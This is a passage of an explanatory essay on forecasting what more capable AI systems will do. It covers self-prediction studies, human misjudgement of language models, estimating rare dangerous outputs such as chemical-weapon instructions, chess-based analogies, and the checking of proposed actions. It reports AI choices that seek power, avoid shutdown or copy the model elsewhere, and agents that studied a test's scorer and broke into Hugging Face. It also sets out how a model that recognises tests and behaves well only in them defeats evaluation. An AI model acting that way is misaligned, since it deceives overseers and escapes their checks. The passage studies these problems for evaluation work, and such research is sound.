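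Forecasts based on past behaviour can also go out of date. Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed some of its answers to other prompts. Where its answers changed, it predicted its new behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7%, although nobody had trained it to predict the new answers. An outside forecaster relying on the old record would not have adjusted in this way.

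A forecaster may only need to predict whether the target's answer will be correct. Binder and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues that compared how well models predict their own knowledge and that of other models. Models at about the level of GPT-3 tended to predict themselves better, though the results were mixed. Those models are far weaker than today's, but the result fits the later experiment, in which familiarity with the target mattered more than the forecaster's strength.

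### Where people expect capable models to succeed

People make such forecasts whenever they decide which tasks to give to an AI model. They usually ask it a few questions and guess from the answers what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses with a survey in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw a model's answer to another question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, and the researchers collected 18,972 judgements.

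For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the second answer didn't change anyone's estimate. People do generalise when two questions seem related, but they can be wrong. For example, someone who has seen a model solve a hard physics problem may assume it can do simple arithmetic, because a person who could solve the problem could almost certainly do the arithmetic.

Vafa and colleagues show how a better model can produce worse results. Suppose model A answers arithmetic questions perfectly and fails at everything else. Model B is also perfect at arithmetic and can do multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus. A user works out A's limits and gives it 100 arithmetic questions, and A gets them all right. The user decides B is good at mathematics and gives it 100 questions of each of the three types. B gets only 67% right, although it can answer everything that A can.

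Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes had minor consequences, but worse when mistakes had serious consequences, because people were too confident in the largest models after a short interaction. For example, suppose a correct answer gains a user $1, and the user believes a model has a 95% chance of being right when the true chance is 80%. If a mistake costs $1, the user still gains 60 cents per question on average. If a mistake costs $9, the user expects to gain 50 cents per question but loses $1 on average.

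The participants saw only one answer from a model that the survey didn't name, so they had less evidence than someone who has used the same model for months. The models in the study are also old by now, but forecasters will make the same mistake whenever they wrongly assume that a system's abilities are distributed like a person's.

People's estimates were fairly regular. Vafa and colleagues trained several programs to predict when a participant would change an estimate, and BERT, a small language model from 2018, did better than larger and newer models. As with the shallow version of Stockfish, the more capable program did not predict human behaviour better.

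### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A company that releases a language model may want to know whether the model will ever explain how to make a poison gas. The company can test a thousand requests before the release, but users may send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for estimating the risk across more requests than the company tests.

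The *elicitation probability* of a request is the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that the model refuses a hundred times in a row may still have an elicitation probability of one in ten thousand. A forecaster can therefore learn from a test in which nothing went wrong, if she can calculate these small probabilities or sample enough replies.

The risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that one request in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor whenever n grows tenfold. In symbols,

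−log(−log Q(n)) = c + d log n, 

where c and d are numbers that they fit to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10^5, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 10^4. The exponent has fallen from 5 to 4, a factor of 0.8. Applying the same factor for each further tenfold increase in requests, the forecaster should expect the riskiest of 10,000 requests to have an exponent of about 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 2.56. An exponent of 2.56 is a probability of roughly 1 in 360, about 28 times the highest she is likely to have seen in the test.

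Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their combinations of test size and release size, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests.

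The average error over all the combinations was 1.7 powers of ten. If 72% of those forecasts were off by at most one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of these large errors presumably concerned very small probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02. Such errors are tolerable for a forecaster who only wants to know whether a request will work most of the time, but not for one who must add up tiny risks over a billion requests.

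Tiny risks do add up. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing the instructions, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^100,000 ≈ 99.3%.

No single request here is dangerous. The forecaster can be nearly certain that one of them will succeed, even though she can't predict which.

Jones and colleagues also forecast choices that looked like attempts to gain power, avoid being switched off or copy the model elsewhere. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer two-option questions under each set. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had raised the probability above 50%, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler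 method. They warn that these answers may not match what a model does in more open-ended situations.

The forecaster in these experiments is a straight line with two adjustable numbers. It is much simpler than the language model and contains no knowledge of chemistry, but its forecasts are useful because it predicts a frequency rather than a particular reply.

### Time, repetition and access

A weak forecaster can also make up for some of the capability gap with resources that the agent doesn't have when it acts, such as extra time. A typical chess position has 30 to 40 legal moves. According to Regan, *alpha-beta search*, the standard way of skipping irrelevant lines, reduces the work at best to about that of searching six moves per position. Each extra ply then takes about six times as long. If the forecaster's computer looks three plies less far ahead in three minutes than the agent's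 does, it needs 6³ = 216 times as long to catch up, or nearly 11 hours per move.

Extra machines help less than extra time because chess programs don't get the full benefit of additional processors. Modern programs use further shortcuts, which reduce the computation needed for each ply for both sides.

Repeated runs help a forecaster estimate how often a partly random agent will take an action. Suppose a language model chooses to delete a file in 30% of runs. The forecaster's best prediction for any single run is that it won't, and she will be wrong 30% of the time. The agent gets only one attempt when the file is real, but she can test it 1,000 times from the same starting point. Her estimate of the deletion rate will then usually be within three percentage points.

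Access to an agent's internal workings could give earlier warning of its actions, but a half-finished computation may predict the result poorly. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) examines which moves the network of Leela Chess Zero would favour if it stopped after each of its layers. The moves from later layers are stronger and solve more puzzles. But the ranking of moves has little to do with the final ranking until late in the network, and later layers sometimes drop a correct puzzle solution that an earlier layer favoured. The moves favoured halfway through would therefore be reasonable chess but a poor forecast of Leela's choice. Language models typically settle on their output more smoothly, so the same technique may work better for them.

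Access to stored results can help a forecaster more than skill does. By 1978 Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, had computed a table of perfect play for every position with a king and queen against a king and rook. It showed that the rook could often leave its king and delay capture for up to 31 moves, whereas human players had believed it had to stay close. Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with the queen against this defence within the 50 moves allowed by the rules. Browne failed, studied the ending at length, and on his second try captured the rook on the 50th move. A beginner with the table could have predicted the defensive moves that surprised Browne, except where several were equally good.

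Such tables now cover every position with up to seven pieces and take up 140 terabytes. If they list a position as drawn, no opponent, however capable, can beat a player who follows the table.

Computer scientists have proved that finding perfect play in chess on an N × N board, without the rule that ends a game after 50 uneventful moves, is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. No method can therefore find perfect play quickly on every large board, so a forecaster can be sure that even a superintelligence will not always play perfectly on large boards. As Regan points out, the proof doesn't establish how hard chess is on the usual 8 × 8 board. The forecaster also can't use it to predict which mistake the superintelligence will make.

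### Checking an action instead of finding it

A forecaster who can't predict an action may still be able to judge it once the agent proposes it. Factoring is the classic example. Someone who wants to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 may have to try many candidates, but if a program proposes 89 and 97, they can check the answer with one multiplication.

Checking a forced checkmate in chess takes much less work than finding it, but still requires some search. Suppose a program claims that White can force checkmate within three moves by each side, and that every position has 35 legal moves. To find the mate by trying everything, a player would have to examine 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, sequences. If the program also supplies White's answer to every reply, she only has to check Black's choices, which gives 35³ = 42,875 sequences. Alpha-beta search also saves work because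 one good answer is enough to refute a bad move.

This is a huge reduction, but the checker's work still multiplies by 35 with each further move. Also, most chess moves don't lead to a forced mate. When a program makes a quiet move to improve its position slightly, there is no short proof that the move is good, so the checker has to rely on her own judgement of the positions that follow.

*Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail, 2022) scores more than 200 million moves from games between chess programs. A player's score for a game is the total amount by which its moves reduced its expected result, as estimated by another program, with a win counting as 1 point. A perfect judge could never give a total below zero, because its rating of a position would already assume the best move. But the best version of Stockfish averaged −0.29 per game, which means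 that, on balance, its moves raised its expected result in the judging program's estimate. Ismail takes this as a sign that the strongest programs are superior to the ones that evaluate them.

A weak checker who treated every unexpected move as a mistake would therefore misjudge these programs. But she can tell from the negative score that her ratings are unreliable for this player, even if she never finds out what she missed.

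Checking gets harder if the agent knows how the checker judges. Ismail calls a scoring method *gamingproof* if a player can't expect to raise her score by making a move she considers inferior. His method typically loses this property when the player is more intelligent than the scoring machine or has access to a better one. She can then look for moves that the scoring machine overrates. Factoring doesn't have this weakness, because a wrong pair of numbers never multiplies to the right result.

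### Behaviour that nobody thought to count

The successes above mostly concern ordinary moves and behaviours that someone had specified in advance. Jones and colleagues, for instance, had to choose the 19 substances and decide which words in a reply would count as useful instructions. Their method can estimate how often a model will reveal a recipe that never appeared in the test, but not how often it will do something nobody thought to look for.

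Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts 99.9% of an agent's actions, and the agent takes 10,000 actions a day. The ten actions she mispredicts each day might all be harmless differences in wording, or they might include the only action that week that moved money or gave another program access to a server. More capable agents are likely to make this problem worse, since they have more strategies she has never considered. She should therefore count her errors separately for actions she can't reverse.

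A forecaster can notice unusual behavior without having foreseen the strategy behind it. If an agent that normally opens ten files opens a thousand, she can pause to investigate. This helps only if the strategy looks unusual from the outside and leaves her time to react.

### When a trial run misleads

The simplest way to predict what a system will do is to run it and watch. This requires no theory of the system's goals and works however complex the system is. But a trial run is a reliable guide only if the system behaves the same way in use. Jones and colleagues assume it does, because they draw the test requests and the later requests from the same source.

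Under that assumption, a clean record is strong evidence that harm is rare. If a system does harm in 0.1% of runs, the chance of seeing no harm in 3,000 runs is about 5%. A forecaster who sees 3,000 clean runs can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

Now suppose that the system recognises some tests and behaves well in those. If the true rate of harm is b and it recognises a share r of the tests, the forecaster will observe a rate of

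(1 − r) × b.

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, 3,000 clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of 1%, ten times as high as the evaluator thinks. If it recognises all of them, she can't learn anything about how it behaves outside the tests, however many clean runs she sees.

Binder and colleagues worry that a model with knowledge of itself could work out facts about how people are testing it. In their experiments, training a model to predict its own behaviour did not consistently improve its performance on most tasks in a benchmark of such awareness, but the models were from 2024. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could plainly reason about a test while they were in it, since many of them studied its scorer. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a present-day agent has no view of the test, although this doesn't show that the agents would have behaved better or worse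 outside one.

A forecaster can make tests harder for a system to recognize by building them from real requests, which Jones and colleagues suggest taking from past usage or a small early release. She can also compare tests that differ in how artificial they look. If a system does harm in 0.1% of obviously invented tasks and 0.8% of tasks copied from real work, the lower figure is a poor forecast of its behavior in real use, whatever the reason for the difference. If the two rates agree, that is somewhat reassuring, although a sufficiently perceptive system might recognize both kinds of task as tests.

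A realistic test of an agent that acts in the world can itself cause harm, as the Hugging Face break-in did. To prevent this, a tester can cut the agent off from real networks, money and people, but each restriction gives the agent another clue that the situation isn't real.
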